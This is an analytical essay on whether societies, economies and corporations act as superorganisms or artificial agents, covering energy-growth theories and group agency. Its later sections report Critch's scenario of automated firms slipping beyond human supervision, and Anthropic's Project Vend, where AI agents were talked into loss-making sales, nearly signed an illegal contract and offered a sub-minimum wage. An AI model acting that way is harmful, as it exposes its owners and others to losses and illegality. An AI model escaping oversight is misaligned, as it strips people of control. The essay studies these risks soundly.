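In their conversation, Wilson objected to Heylighen that a system becomes adaptive as a whole only if something selects it as a whole. Otherwise it may only be stable. Some primate societies are stable because bullies have won, and many ecosystems are stable without working well for their members. Wilson thinks the economists' invisible hand, by which self-interested people unintentionally serve everyone, works only in a group that such selection has already shaped.

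Heylighen replied that a system can improve without dying. When Belgium elects a new government, a new regime replaces one that didn't work, but nobody says Belgium has died. Wilson answered that the old regime has died, and that in business most innovation comes from new firms replacing old ones.

Heylighen is right that a single system can learn, as a brain does throughout its life. But learning requires a standard of success. A brain's standards, such as pain and hunger, come from the selection of its ancestors, and Belgium's standard comes from its voters. Global society has no electorate and no ancestors that competed with other global societies, so Heylighen has shown how it could change but not why it would improve.

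Selection does operate inside global society, where it may make matters worse. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, argue that competition between human groups has favoured larger groups that exploit their environment more intensively. Looking after the whole planet would require global institutions. Selection could produce these only if there were many global societies, each with its own planet, but, as Waring and colleagues write, "we have only one patch".

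Waring and colleagues compare about 200 countries, which have a generation time of around 250 years, with an estimated 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. At these rates, the world replaces fewer than one country a year but at least 15 million companies, so selection can act much faster on companies. A company can often leave land it has ruined, while a country cannot, so selection among companies should favour those that acquire resources even if others bear the damage. Some writers go further and treat energy use as the aim of the whole economy.

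Global cooperation is still possible. Waring and colleagues mention the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and concede that their models leave out foresight. People can agree on a rule because they foresee what will happen without it, which no ant colony can do. But such a rule gets its purpose from the people who made it and depends on them to keep it in force.

### Planetary intelligence

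Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, propose that intelligence can belong to a whole planet. Walker's later essay for general readers, *Planetary Intelligence*, argues that humanity has technology on a planetary scale but not yet the intelligence to steer it. No individual has enough information to deal with climate change or nuclear weapons, just as no single ant has enough to choose a nest. People therefore need collectives that have enough information, including automatic systems that monitor the planet over decades or centuries.

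Walker supports this with the history of life. Early organisms probably used many different genetic codes. Life spread across the planet once organisms shared a single code, much as computers now share internet protocols. Later, cells joined into bodies and individuals into societies. She concludes that the next transition can happen "and that it must".

The examples better support the claim that individuals can form a successful collective than the claim that they must. Some cells and insects did, but many others failed or never started, and biologists study the survivors. A planet has only one attempt, and needing a planetary intelligence doesn't cause one to evolve. Walker partly recognises this when she writes that people, unlike cells or ants, can learn from past transitions and work towards the next. On that view, planetary intelligence is something people would build deliberately.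 This avoids the single-society objection, but someone has to choose the intelligence's aims, and we can't learn from evolution who that should be.

The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research told a Harvard audience that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). He asked them to think of it in terms of James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, in which life and the Earth regulate themselves together. Weyl may well be right that separating AI from people is dangerous, but Gaia is poor support for that view. Waring and colleagues write that the evidence doesn't bear out the original hypothesis, and that complex self-regulation of this kind evolves in populations of competing systems.

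### Humans and AI as one individual

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in 2025 whether people and AI could merge into something that natural selection treats as a unit. The complex cells of animals and plants arose through such a merger, between two microbes that once lived separately and now reproduce together. In the opening of their article, reproduced in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they imagine an AI spread through the world's institutions that doesn't replicate but learns from people and shapes them in turn. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists what Rainey and Hochberg regard as early signs of a merger, such as AI's influence on whom people marry and which jobs they get.

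The objection to a single worldwide society also applies to a single worldwide AI, as Rainey (2026) largely accepts in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. A combination of humans and AI would be an evolutionary individual only if such combinations varied, reproduced and passed on their traits. An AI that persists and receives updates can change the conditions under which people evolve, but neither it nor the combination has offspring.

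Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes two ways to meet the conditions. AI systems might reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people, as the two microbes did, or parents might pass AI systems on to their children. The second, he writes, would only require someone to copy algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's. He thinks this is much more likely than humans evolving sterile castes like those of ants.

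His example of businesses is more worrying because it needs no change in how people raise children. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring that resemble them. If a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site and hire people to work with it. Suppose one kind of firm founds three such copies in each generation, another kind founds two, and the parent firms then close. If the two kinds start out equally common, the first makes up 88 per cent of the total after five generations (243 firms for every 32 of the second). The first kind becomes the norm whatever the reason it spreads faster, even if the reason is that its staff never question the software.

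This proposal avoids the single-society objection because it involves millions of competing firms. For the same reason, it doesn't lead to Heylighen's superorganism. Selection would produce many human–AI individuals with competing interests, and the planet they share would still have no rivals. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) adds that even a true evolutionary individual would need further organisation before it could count as a single mind.

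The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* stresses that Rainey doesn't predict such a transition, but sets out how one could be recognised. Of the two microbes that merged, one gave rise to the cell's nucleus, which took over control, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey argues that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having invented AI would not protect them. Hochberg, in the institute's announcement, calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. Mitochondria have done extremely well by number of copies, which is what counts in natural selection.

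## The world economy as an energy-consuming superorganism

In *Economics for the future*, Hagens (2020) calls the world economy a mindless, energy-hungry superorganism, which ran on a constant 17 trillion watts in 2018. In his view, nobody steers it, not even billionaires, politicians or a secret cabal, and it doesn't shrink voluntarily.

Nate Hagens, who worked in finance before turning to ecological economics, compares the economy with a flock of starlings. Each bird does what its neighbours do, avoids getting too close and flies towards the centre, and the flock makes shapes that no bird planned. He thinks most modern people also follow three rules: they work with others to obtain a financial surplus, do what their culture approves of, and spend the surplus on comfort and fun.

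### From a dairy farm to the world economy

Hagens starts with psychology. People care how they compare with others, and in rich countries they compete through their cars, homes and holidays. A full stomach stops a person eating, but stock traders and gamers get no such signal that they have had enough.

People then cooperate in firms and countries to earn more, and they use a lot of energy because fossil fuel is far cheaper than human effort. A barrel of oil can do about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of work and a labourer about 0.6 in a day, so a barrel can do the work of one labourer for eleven years. Hagens reduces this to four and a half years because people turn energy into useful work more efficiently. On a dairy farm, milking one cow by hand takes 120 hours a year. Electric milking machines cut this to 27 hours and full automation to 12, and the value of an hour's work rises from $5 to $19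 and then to $25. The fully automatic dairy also uses nearly three times as much electricity per cow as the simpler machines, although a farmer buys it to earn more rather than to use more energy.

Debt makes it hard for the economy to stop growing. Banks create money by lending it, and borrowers spend it on things that take energy to make. Hagens therefore calls debt a claim on future energy, which people can honour only if the economy keeps growing. Governments also want growth because they have debts and pensions to pay.

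The psychology matters less to this argument than Hagens suggests. A farmer who cares nothing for status still has to compete on price with neighbours who have automated. The other steps are a fairly ordinary account of incentives and externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. For example, the farmer's electricity bill doesn't include the damage from the power station's carbon dioxide.

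### An economy that grows like a cow

Carey King, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin and author of the book *The Economic Superorganism*, argues that an economy short of energy behaves like an ant colony short of food, according to Resilience's *The Economic Superorganism by Carey W. King* (2021). His technical work gives stronger support for the comparison.

Large animals need less energy per kilogram than small ones. In mammals, resting energy use rises roughly with mass to the power of 3/4. King (2021), in *Interdependence of Growth, Structure, Size and Resource Consumption*, reports a similar pattern in the world economy since around 1970. Energy use has risen roughly with output to the power of 2/3, so doubling output takes about 59 per cent more energy. From 1900 to around 1970, energy use and output grew at about the same rate.

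People usually credit this improvement to better technology. King points out that a growing animal becomes more efficient without deciding to, and asks how we can be sure that the economy's improvement is deliberate. He built a model with two industries, one that extracts a natural resource and one that makes machines. Even in runs where the machines never become more efficient, output grows faster than resource use for a while, as the economy becomes large relative to its resource and its growth slows. King concludes that such a period is evidence for limits to growth, although many people take it as evidence against them.

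When the machines become more efficient, each unit of output needs less of the resource, but profits rise and the owners invest them in more machines. Total extraction therefore reaches a higher level, a result known as the rebound effect.

King has shown that an economy can appear to save resources without better technology, but he has not shown that the real economy has done so. His model has no government and only one natural resource, and he did not calibrate it to a real economy. It also assumes that the resource is limited, so we can't use it to judge whether the real economy is near a limit.

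In Economics from the Top Down's *A Review of Carey King’s ‘The Economic Superorganism’* (2021), Blair Fix likes the metaphor's stress on physical limits but objects that it plays down conflict. People exploit each other and go to war much more than the cells of a body do. King's own model supports Fix, because a struggle between people determines who loses income under the same physical limit. When extraction peaks, workers with full bargaining power keep their wages and profits fall to zero, but if workers have lost that power, profits survive at the expense of wages.

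### Garrett's fixed ratio

The atmospheric scientist Tim Garrett makes the strongest claim about energy and the economy. Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2022), in *Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history*, add up the world's inflation-adjusted output, *Y*, over the whole of history and call the total *W*. They compare it with *E*, the energy the world uses in a year, and find that between 1970 and 2019

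*W*/*E* = 5.50 ± 0.21,

in trillions of 2019 dollars per exajoule a year. (An exajoule is a billion billion joules, and the world used 609 of them in 2019.) Over those years annual output rose by a factor of 4.5, but energy use rose by 2.8 and *W* by 2.7.

If the ratio is really constant, then *W* and *E* must grow in step. Since *W* grows each year by that year's output,

*Y* = 5.5 × (yearly increase in *E*).

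Output in 2019 was about $84 trillion, so energy use would have to rise by about 15 exajoules every year just to keep output at that level. If energy use stopped rising, real output would fall to zero. Garrett and colleagues accept this strange result and suggest that it would take the form of hyperinflation, as decay cancelled out whatever people produced.

Early critics objected that the world uses less and less energy per dollar of GDP. Garrett (2014), in *GDP is not Wealth*, replies that they confused one year's output with the sum of all years' output. He is right about that, since his ratio can stay constant while energy per dollar of GDP falls.

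Hanley (2025), in *Toward better understanding of energy in economics*, makes better objections. Garrett modelled his theory on a snowflake, which grows by one unchanging mechanism, whereas the economy consists of some 359 million firms that keep changing their products and machines. Hanley sees no reason for their combined efficiency to stay constant, and finds that the ratio has risen since 1970. Nolthenius (2025), in *A response to the Hanley submission critique*, checked the figures independently and found the ratio essentially constant.

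The two disagree about a small trend in the ratio between energy use and *W*, which could hardly have changed quickly. *W* is a sum over thousands of years, so one more year adds only 2 or 3 per cent to it. Energy use also grew by about 2 per cent a year on average, and two smooth curves with similar growth rates have a fairly steady ratio whether or not one causes the other. Fifty years of data are therefore much weaker evidence than fifty independent observations would be.

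The years since 2019 are a better test because Garrett and colleagues did not use them to find the ratio. If output averaged its 2019 level over the next six years, a cautious assumption, *W* reached at least $4,050 trillion by the end of 2025. At a ratio of 5.5, energy use should have been about 736 exajoules. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 655 exajoules, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). The ratio was therefore about 6.2, well outside the range Garrett and colleagues gave.

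Garrett and colleagues warn that their relation can't capture short-term events such as pandemics, and agencies differ in how they count energy from wind and sunlight. The gap may therefore shrink. But for now the ratio looks like a rough description of fifty years and is a poor basis for predicting that output would vanish if energy use stopped growing.

### Can output grow without more energy?

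Hagens wrote that energy needs rise "in lockstep" with world GDP. His evidence includes a correlation of 99.4 per cent between 1965 and 2012, but two quantities can be almost perfectly correlated even if one grows much more slowly than the other. By his own figures, energy use per dollar of GDP fell by about a quarter over that period.

The *Statistical Review of World Energy* has tracked these figures for some 75 years. Since its first edition, energy use has grown sixfold and the world economy fourteenfold, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. This is close to King's exponent (14 to the power of 2/3 is 5.8). It is a long way from lockstep, but energy use has still kept rising. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) reports another rise of 1.7 per cent in 2025, to just over 600 exajoules.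 (The IEA's higher total rose by 1.3 per cent.)

Emissions need not rise with energy use, because energy can come from sources other than carbon. Hagens acknowledges that more than 20 countries have cut their greenhouse gas emissions since 2003 while their economies grew, but objects that they moved their dirtiest manufacturing abroad. That explains part of the fall, but Britain's emissions have also fallen, though by less, when its imports are counted.

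Globally, Hagens has been right so far that renewables add to fossil fuels without replacing them. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026) reports that coal, oil and gas all reached record highs in 2025, although their share of energy supply fell to a record low of 86 per cent. But the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) reports that solar power contributed more than any other source to the growth in supply that year, for the first time. If clean sources grow by more each year than total demand does, fossil fuel use has to fall. Hagens considered it unlikely that the economy would grow while emissions fell, so if that happened it would be evidence against his view.

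### AI as an accelerator

In 2023 Hagens discussed AI with the social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, a three-and-a-half-hour episode of his podcast, The Great Simplification. Its underlying question is how, throughout history, groups that used their intelligence to get ahead have outcompeted groups that showed wisdom and restraint. AI adds to the kind of intelligence that wins such contests. Hagens introduces the episode as a conversation about how AI speeds up the superorganism's extraction of resources and damage to the climate.

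Schmachtenberger argues that if a group builds increasingly general AI to pursue any goal narrower than the thriving of all life, it "will kill the thriving of all life" (organism.earth, *Daniel Schmachtenberger*). This is too strong. A hospital that uses AI to shorten its waiting lists also has a narrow goal, and whether it harms anyone depends on what it can ignore and who can stop it. The argument works better for a mining company, which might use AI to find ore faster while other people still live with the rivers it ruins.

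People can correct such harm only if they find out about it and agree on the cause. Schmachtenberger helped found the Consilience Project, which tries to improve "public sensemaking". The worry is that AI speeds up the economy while making such sensemaking harder. A mining company could flood a public inquiry with plausible reports, or residents could dismiss a genuine video of dead fish as a deepfake. AI can also help residents analyse satellite images of the river, so its net effect on what people know is uncertain. But the company earns money from the ore and can pay for more analysis than the residents can, which favours Schmachtenberger's view.

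### How much energy AI uses

The IEA estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. Their demand rose by 17 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026), which brings the total to about 486 terawatt-hours. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world use that year at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centres used about 1.7 per cent of it. The IEA expects world demand to rise by 3.6 per cent in 2026. If data centre demand grows by another 17 per cent that year, its share will rise to about 1.9 per cent.

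Electricity is only part of the energy people use. One terawatt-hour is 0.0036 exajoules, so

486 × 0.0036 ≈ 1.75 exajoules,

or 0.27 per cent of the IEA's 655. That is a little unfair, because power stations burn more energy than they deliver. But even if all the electricity came from fossil fuels and two-thirds of their energy went to waste, data centres would account for only about 5 exajoules, or 0.8 per cent. AI's own share is smaller still, since data centres also store photographs and run websites.

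Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) lists industry, household appliances and commercial buildings, rather than data centres, as the main drivers of rising electricity use. In the United States, however, data centres are among the leading causes of growth in 2026, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). A new data centre may also cause serious problems for a town whose grid has to supply it, even if world electricity use hardly changes.

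Hagens, in *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism*, says that AI's environmental risks go much further than powering the machines. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the world economy would grow by 3 per cent a year without AI and 4 per cent with it. After ten years, output would be about 10 per cent higher with AI. With King's exponent of 2/3, energy use would be between 6 and 7 per cent higher. On a total of around 800 exajoules a year by then, that is about 53 exajoules more. Data centres would need about 25 exajoules a year if they kept growing by 17 per cent a year over the decade, even on the generous count that includes wasted heat.

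The extra percentage point is an assumption, and nobody has measured AI's effect on world growth well enough to replace it. Growth from software might also need less energy than past growth did. Hagens distinguishes technology that saves energy or finds new sources of it from technology that replaces human labour or gives people new ways to use energy. AI can do all of these. For example, it might design a better battery and also run the factory that makes a million more cars.

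### Does the economy want growth?

Hagens writes that the superorganism has survival instincts of its own, which override the people in it. The idea has some support if "wants growth" means only that growth is a goal of the system as a whole. Fossil fuel use fell in the financial crisis of 2009 and again in the pandemic, and both times it later rose to new records. The idea also implies that the rest of the system may cancel out a local improvement. If data centres become twice as efficient, for example, computing may become cheaper and people may buy more than twice as much of it, so total electricity use would rise. Governments can't easily act as an outside check, because they rely on growth to pay their debts.

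Economists can explain all of this without a superorganism. William Stanley Jevons described the rebound effect in 1865, when he noticed that better steam engines had made coal more useful and increased the demand for it. We can also use prices to predict when the effect should be weak, for example if a tax on energy rises as machines improve, which we couldn't predict from the claim that the superorganism wants growth.

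It also leaves unclear what the superorganism is trying to increase. Energy use, output and profit usually rise together, but after the oil shocks of the 1970s, expensive oil led firms to use less energy per dollar of output. An organism seeking more energy should have resisted this change, whereas firms seeking profit had good reason to make it. Japan's economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s, and the country now uses less energy than it did in 2000. Japanese governments have borrowed enormous sums to restore faster growth, so some people there clearly want it, but the economy itself has not restored it. The economy also cannot have inherited a survival instinct because, like Heylighen's global society, it has no ancestors.

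Incentives also explain investment in AI more usefully than the appetite of a superorganism does. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects them to invest 75 per cent more in 2026. If each company is spending because it fears that the others will get ahead, an agreement that binds all five could slow them down, but an appeal to one of them probably wouldn't.

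A limit on energy use could distinguish between the two views. Suppose a large group of countries capped the electricity that data centres may use. If incentives alone explain the growth in energy use, companies would use less electricity or move abroad, whichever was cheaper, and total energy use could fall if moving were expensive enough. If Hagens is right that the system as a whole seeks energy, energy use elsewhere should grow by as much as the cap prevented, even if moving were that expensive.

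## Corporations as artificial agents that already exist

A company is more likely than the world economy to have goals of its own. It has founders who gave it a purpose, a board that makes decisions, and rivals that can put it out of business. In *Emergences*, the inventor and computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis (2019) counts companies and states as artificial intelligences that already exist and are superhuman in some respects. He argues that people created them to serve people, but that their goals have diverged from those of their founders, shareholders, employees and customers.

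Hillis gives the example of Facebook, where nobody decided to help conspiracy theorists form groups, but the business model had that effect. Large companies can also follow the details of every bill in Congress, which no private person can do, and he thinks governments therefore respond more and more to companies.

Hillis explains why nobody controls such a company using Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Heylighen applied to society as a whole. A chief executive can't match the variety of a company of 100,000 people. But this doesn't show that the company has goals of its own, since nobody can control every tree in a forest either, and a forest has no goals. Owners can also still sell a company or close it down, even if they can't supervise every employee.

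His point about software is better. Employees used to be able to ignore a company policy if it was unkind or made no sense in a particular case. Once the company has written the policy into its software, they may be unable to help a customer even if they want to.

In the discussion after the talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik objected that people became much healthier and safer during the industrial age, when modern companies and states arose. If these are superhuman intelligences, they have not so far stopped people from getting what they want. Hillis answered that this depends on the balance of power, and that technology has lately helped large companies coordinate more than it has helped individuals influence them.

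### A familiar danger or a projected fear

The science fiction writer Charles Stross (2017) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". Whatever they sell, they all need revenue, as mammals need to breathe. A company without revenue goes bankrupt or is taken over by a bigger one. Stross therefore looks to the history of companies for clues to how AI will behave, and to the history of regulation for ways control fails. Regulators often come from the industry they regulate, because few other people understand it. Rules also arrive late. The European Union's directive on cookie notices took effect in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track their visitors. But regulation has sometimes worked, and Stross credits it with making cars much safer.

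Hillis and Stross both treat AI risk as a familiar problem, and Hillis suggests that people learn to control corporations before they worry about hypothetical machines. Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, concludes that the fear of superintelligent AI is sincere but is a projection and doesn't reflect a real threat. Elon Musk had described an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang replies that technology companies already behave this way, and that billionaires expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they stopped at nothing themselves. He argues that such an AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. Corporations lack it too, because markets don't reward the people who run them for using their own insight.

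The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answers in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that a resemblance between two things can't show that one of them is unreal. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that doesn't mean engineers will never build one. He adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the worry about AI before Silicon Valley took an interest. As for insight, he argues that Facebook's employees know people value meeting their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on this. A superintelligent AI might similarly understand what people value and pursue something else.

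Alexander is right that the origin of a fear doesn't settle whether it is justified. Chiang's own description of companies supports the worry about AI, because it shows that a system can do harm even when its parts are intelligent and decent. In a later interview, quoted on the web page *Ted Chiang*, Chiang says that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it against people. Someone can accept that and still think AI itself is dangerous.

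### How a group reaches a view that its members reject

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) that what a company wants can't always be reduced to what its managers want, because a group sometimes has to adopt a view that most of its members reject.

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant must pay for an injury. By law, the defendant is liable if they both caused the injury and had a duty of care towards the victim.

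| | Caused the harm? | Duty of care? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | no | no |
| Judge B | no | yes | no |
| Judge C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. The court has accepted both conditions for liability but denied that the defendant is liable. A and C form the majority on the first question, and B and C form it on the second, so only C accepts both conditions. This need not be rare. If each judge answered the first two questions by tossing a coin, it would happen in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9 per cent of the time.

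The court can count the votes on liability and let the defendant go, or count the votes on the two conditions, apply the law, and make the defendant pay although two of the three judges disagree. Pettit calls this choice the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' opinions on every question or keep its own answers consistent, but it can't be certain of doing both.

With three conditions, a group can even overrule everyone in it. In Pettit's example, employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electric shocks. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet each condition has a majority of two to one. If the person in the chair takes a show of hands on each condition and lets logic decide,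 the group gives up its pay rise. (Two conditions would not be enough. If everyone rejects at least one of two conditions, at least half the group must reject the same one, and that condition then has no majority.)

Most groups make decisions one after another rather than voting on a list of conditions in one sitting. A political party might vote in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, a majority might also want to spend more on everything else, even if each member has a consistent plan for paying for what they want. A party that promised all three would be ridiculed, so it has to let its earlier decisions settle the new one or reverse one of them. Either way, it overrules a majority of its members on something. Pettit concludes that any group with a lasting purpose comes under strong pressure to reason as a group. Doing so requires only a procedure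 and a record of past decisions, not a collective consciousness.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) asks whether the dilemma is just a quirk of majority voting or a more general problem. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List had proved that it is general. Any voting method will sometimes fail to give a complete and consistent set of answers if it allows members to hold any consistent opinions, counts all members equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. A group that wants to avoid this has to give up one of these features, for example by giving some questions priority over others.

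*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its representations to achieve those goals. Companies, courts and states can meet this definition, and List describes them as AI systems that run on social rather than electronic hardware. Pedestrians on a street don't meet it, nor do villagers who merely cooperate on a common project. The definition is narrower than Glen Weyl's usage. According to the Harvard Gazette, he also counts religions and cultures as superintelligences, but a culture has no procedure for deciding what it believes.

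The discursive dilemma explains how a group can hold a view that none of its members hold, but not why that view would be harmful. The employees in Pettit's example end up safer, and they could change their procedure at the next meeting. We have to look at competition between companies to explain why very different companies all pursue revenue and why their members find it hard to stop them.

### The production web

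In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story in which competition between companies leads to human extinction, although nobody intends it. The story begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do most of their work, including settling quarrels among their staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every company adopts it.

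The most automated companies then trade more and more with one another, because they can negotiate faster than companies run by people. Some mine materials, others build, and others use robots to make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. For a while people get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to persuade a court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

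Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up with their customers, and countries with strict regulations loosen them or fall behind. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others walk on and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to stay away.

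Something similar would happen if a government closed the most automated steelmaker in the production web. Its customers would order from the next most automated one, which would use the extra income to automate further. Critch therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as making each AI system safe. He advises against treating the process as an agent, which avoids the difficulty Hagens had when he attributed survival instincts to the economy.

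However, shareholders need food and air, so an AI that did what its company's owners wanted should protect the farmland. Looking after people might also cost very little compared with what such an economy could produce. Suppose two groups of automated companies start out equal in size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends some of its income on people and grows by 9 per cent. After fifty years, the second group would still make up 39 per cent of their combined size.

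Supervision could slow growth much more than generosity does. If the second group grows by only 5 per cent a year because its boards insist on understanding every major decision, its share after fifty years is 9 per cent. The growth rates are invented, but based on them, the story seems most plausible for supervision. Boards might give it up first, each because the others have, and later be unable to check whether the companies are still looking after anyone. Better engineering at one company could not prevent this, but an agreement among companies or governments to keep the supervision could.

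### Selection without offspring

Markets select companies differently from the way nature selects organisms, though people often liken the two. Companies seldom have offspring, and a company can copy a competitor's habits within months, which a harvester ant colony can't do with its neighbour's.

The covariance that Twyman and Gardner use for colonies leaves out such copying. The American geneticist George Price wrote down a fuller equation in the 1970s. Applied to companies, it is

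change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* · Δ*z*),

where *z* is some feature of a company, such as the share of its work that it has automated, and *w* is its growth relative to the average. The first term is the effect of selection. The second term, an average across companies, is the effect of changes inside them.

Suppose two companies are the same size, and one has automated 80 per cent of its work and the other 20 per cent, so the average is 50. Over a year, the first grows by 10 per cent and the second doesn't grow. If neither changes its methods, the average weighted by size rises by 1.4 percentage points. If the second company responds by raising its automated share to 50 per cent, the average rises by 15.7 points, of which 14.3 come from imitation. The market has then changed how people work without any company closing or shrinking, mostly because the second company's managers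 feared what would happen if they did nothing.

Imitation is unreliable because managers have to guess which of a rival's habits made it successful. They may copy its open-plan office when it succeeded because of a cheap lease. A company can also buy the rival, which Hillis compares to acquiring genetic material. Bacteria often take up genes from others, but few animals can do anything similar.

Stross reports that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and now last less than 20. Such figures mostly measure how long companies stay in the index, and many leave through mergers, so they don't show that companies die three times as often. Selection may even be weaker among the largest companies, because a company that can get a law changed in its favour has less need to improve at its work. In the discussion with Hillis, the political scientist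 Robert Axelrod said that very large companies try to control their surroundings, for example by influencing regulation or by cooperating with competitors at the consumer's expense.

Lawmakers can also change what the market selects for. If dumping waste in a river saves a factory a million euros and the fine is ten thousand, competition favours factories that dump. Lawmakers can reverse that advantage by raising the fine to ten million, if inspectors usually catch offenders. Nobody can change the conditions desert ants evolve under in this way. People therefore have more control over companies than the comparison with evolution suggests, as long as companies don't decide what the fines are.

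### What changes when AI runs the company

List points out that group agents need people to take part in them, whereas an AI system, once in operation, may need little or no human input. Today's companies make decisions at human speed, depend on staff who can refuse an order or leak a document, can't copy themselves, and are subject to the courts. A company run by AI might lack some of these restraints.

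*Project Vend* (2025) describes an early test in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model lost money, and employees talked it into selling metal cubes at a heavy loss. In December Anthropic reported that weeks with a loss had become rare in a second phase, which used newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Anthropic has since released far more capable models, so the mistakes of 2025 are a poor guide to what AI could do at the end of 2026, but they are more useful as examples of which restraints disappear when an AI runs a business.

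The slow pace of human work was the easiest restraint to remove, because the agents needed no office hours. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the shopkeeper and chief executive agents had exchanged messages all night, though some of the messages were about "eternal transcendence" rather than business. A company whose agents negotiate overnight would be harder for regulators to follow. Regulation can already lag behind companies run by people. Stross notes that Uber had operated for eight years before the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service.

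People, rather than the shop's AI staff, caught its legal mistakes. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shopkeeper and the chief executive were both ready to agree until another human employee pointed out that an American law of 1958 bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also offered someone a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and a person objected. Anthropic says the chief executive shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model. The chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

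Suppose ten employees hear about an illegal plan and each has a 10 per cent chance of objecting. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is 65 per cent. If ten copies of one model replace them and all respond alike, the chance is still 10 per cent. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when such agents fail together, their failure can look like genuine agreement. Copies with different instructions or information may respond differently, and a developer could train every copy to refuse illegal orders, which no employer can do with people. Whether the copies object therefore depends in large part on what the developer and the owner want.

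Copies would also change Pettit's argument. Three identical judges who read the same file would probably give the same answers, so the dilemma would not arise and the court would hold no view that its members reject. A company staffed by copies might therefore be less of a group agent in Pettit's sense and more like one employee doing everyone's work. An owner who shares the copies' aims might welcome this, but everyone else would lose the protection that disagreement inside a company provides.

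So far, a company run by AI can be copied only in part. Anthropic put the same AI shopkeeper in charge of vending machines in New York and London, but people still had to deliver the goods and stack the shelves. A company that consisted mostly of software would face fewer such limits. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, in a talk summarised by Claremont McKenna College, noted that thousands of identical digital agents can study different data and share what they learn. He expects survival of the fittest among superintelligences that compete. A company that copies a successful branch exactly doesn't have to guess which habits mattered. In terms of Price's equation, both selection and imitation could therefore work faster.

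The shop did not behave like the ruthless companies in Chiang's essay. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. So an AI-run company need not pursue profit at any cost. But an owner who loses money this way can give the agents stricter instructions, as Anthropic did to stop the unwise discounts, or choose a model that is less eager to please.

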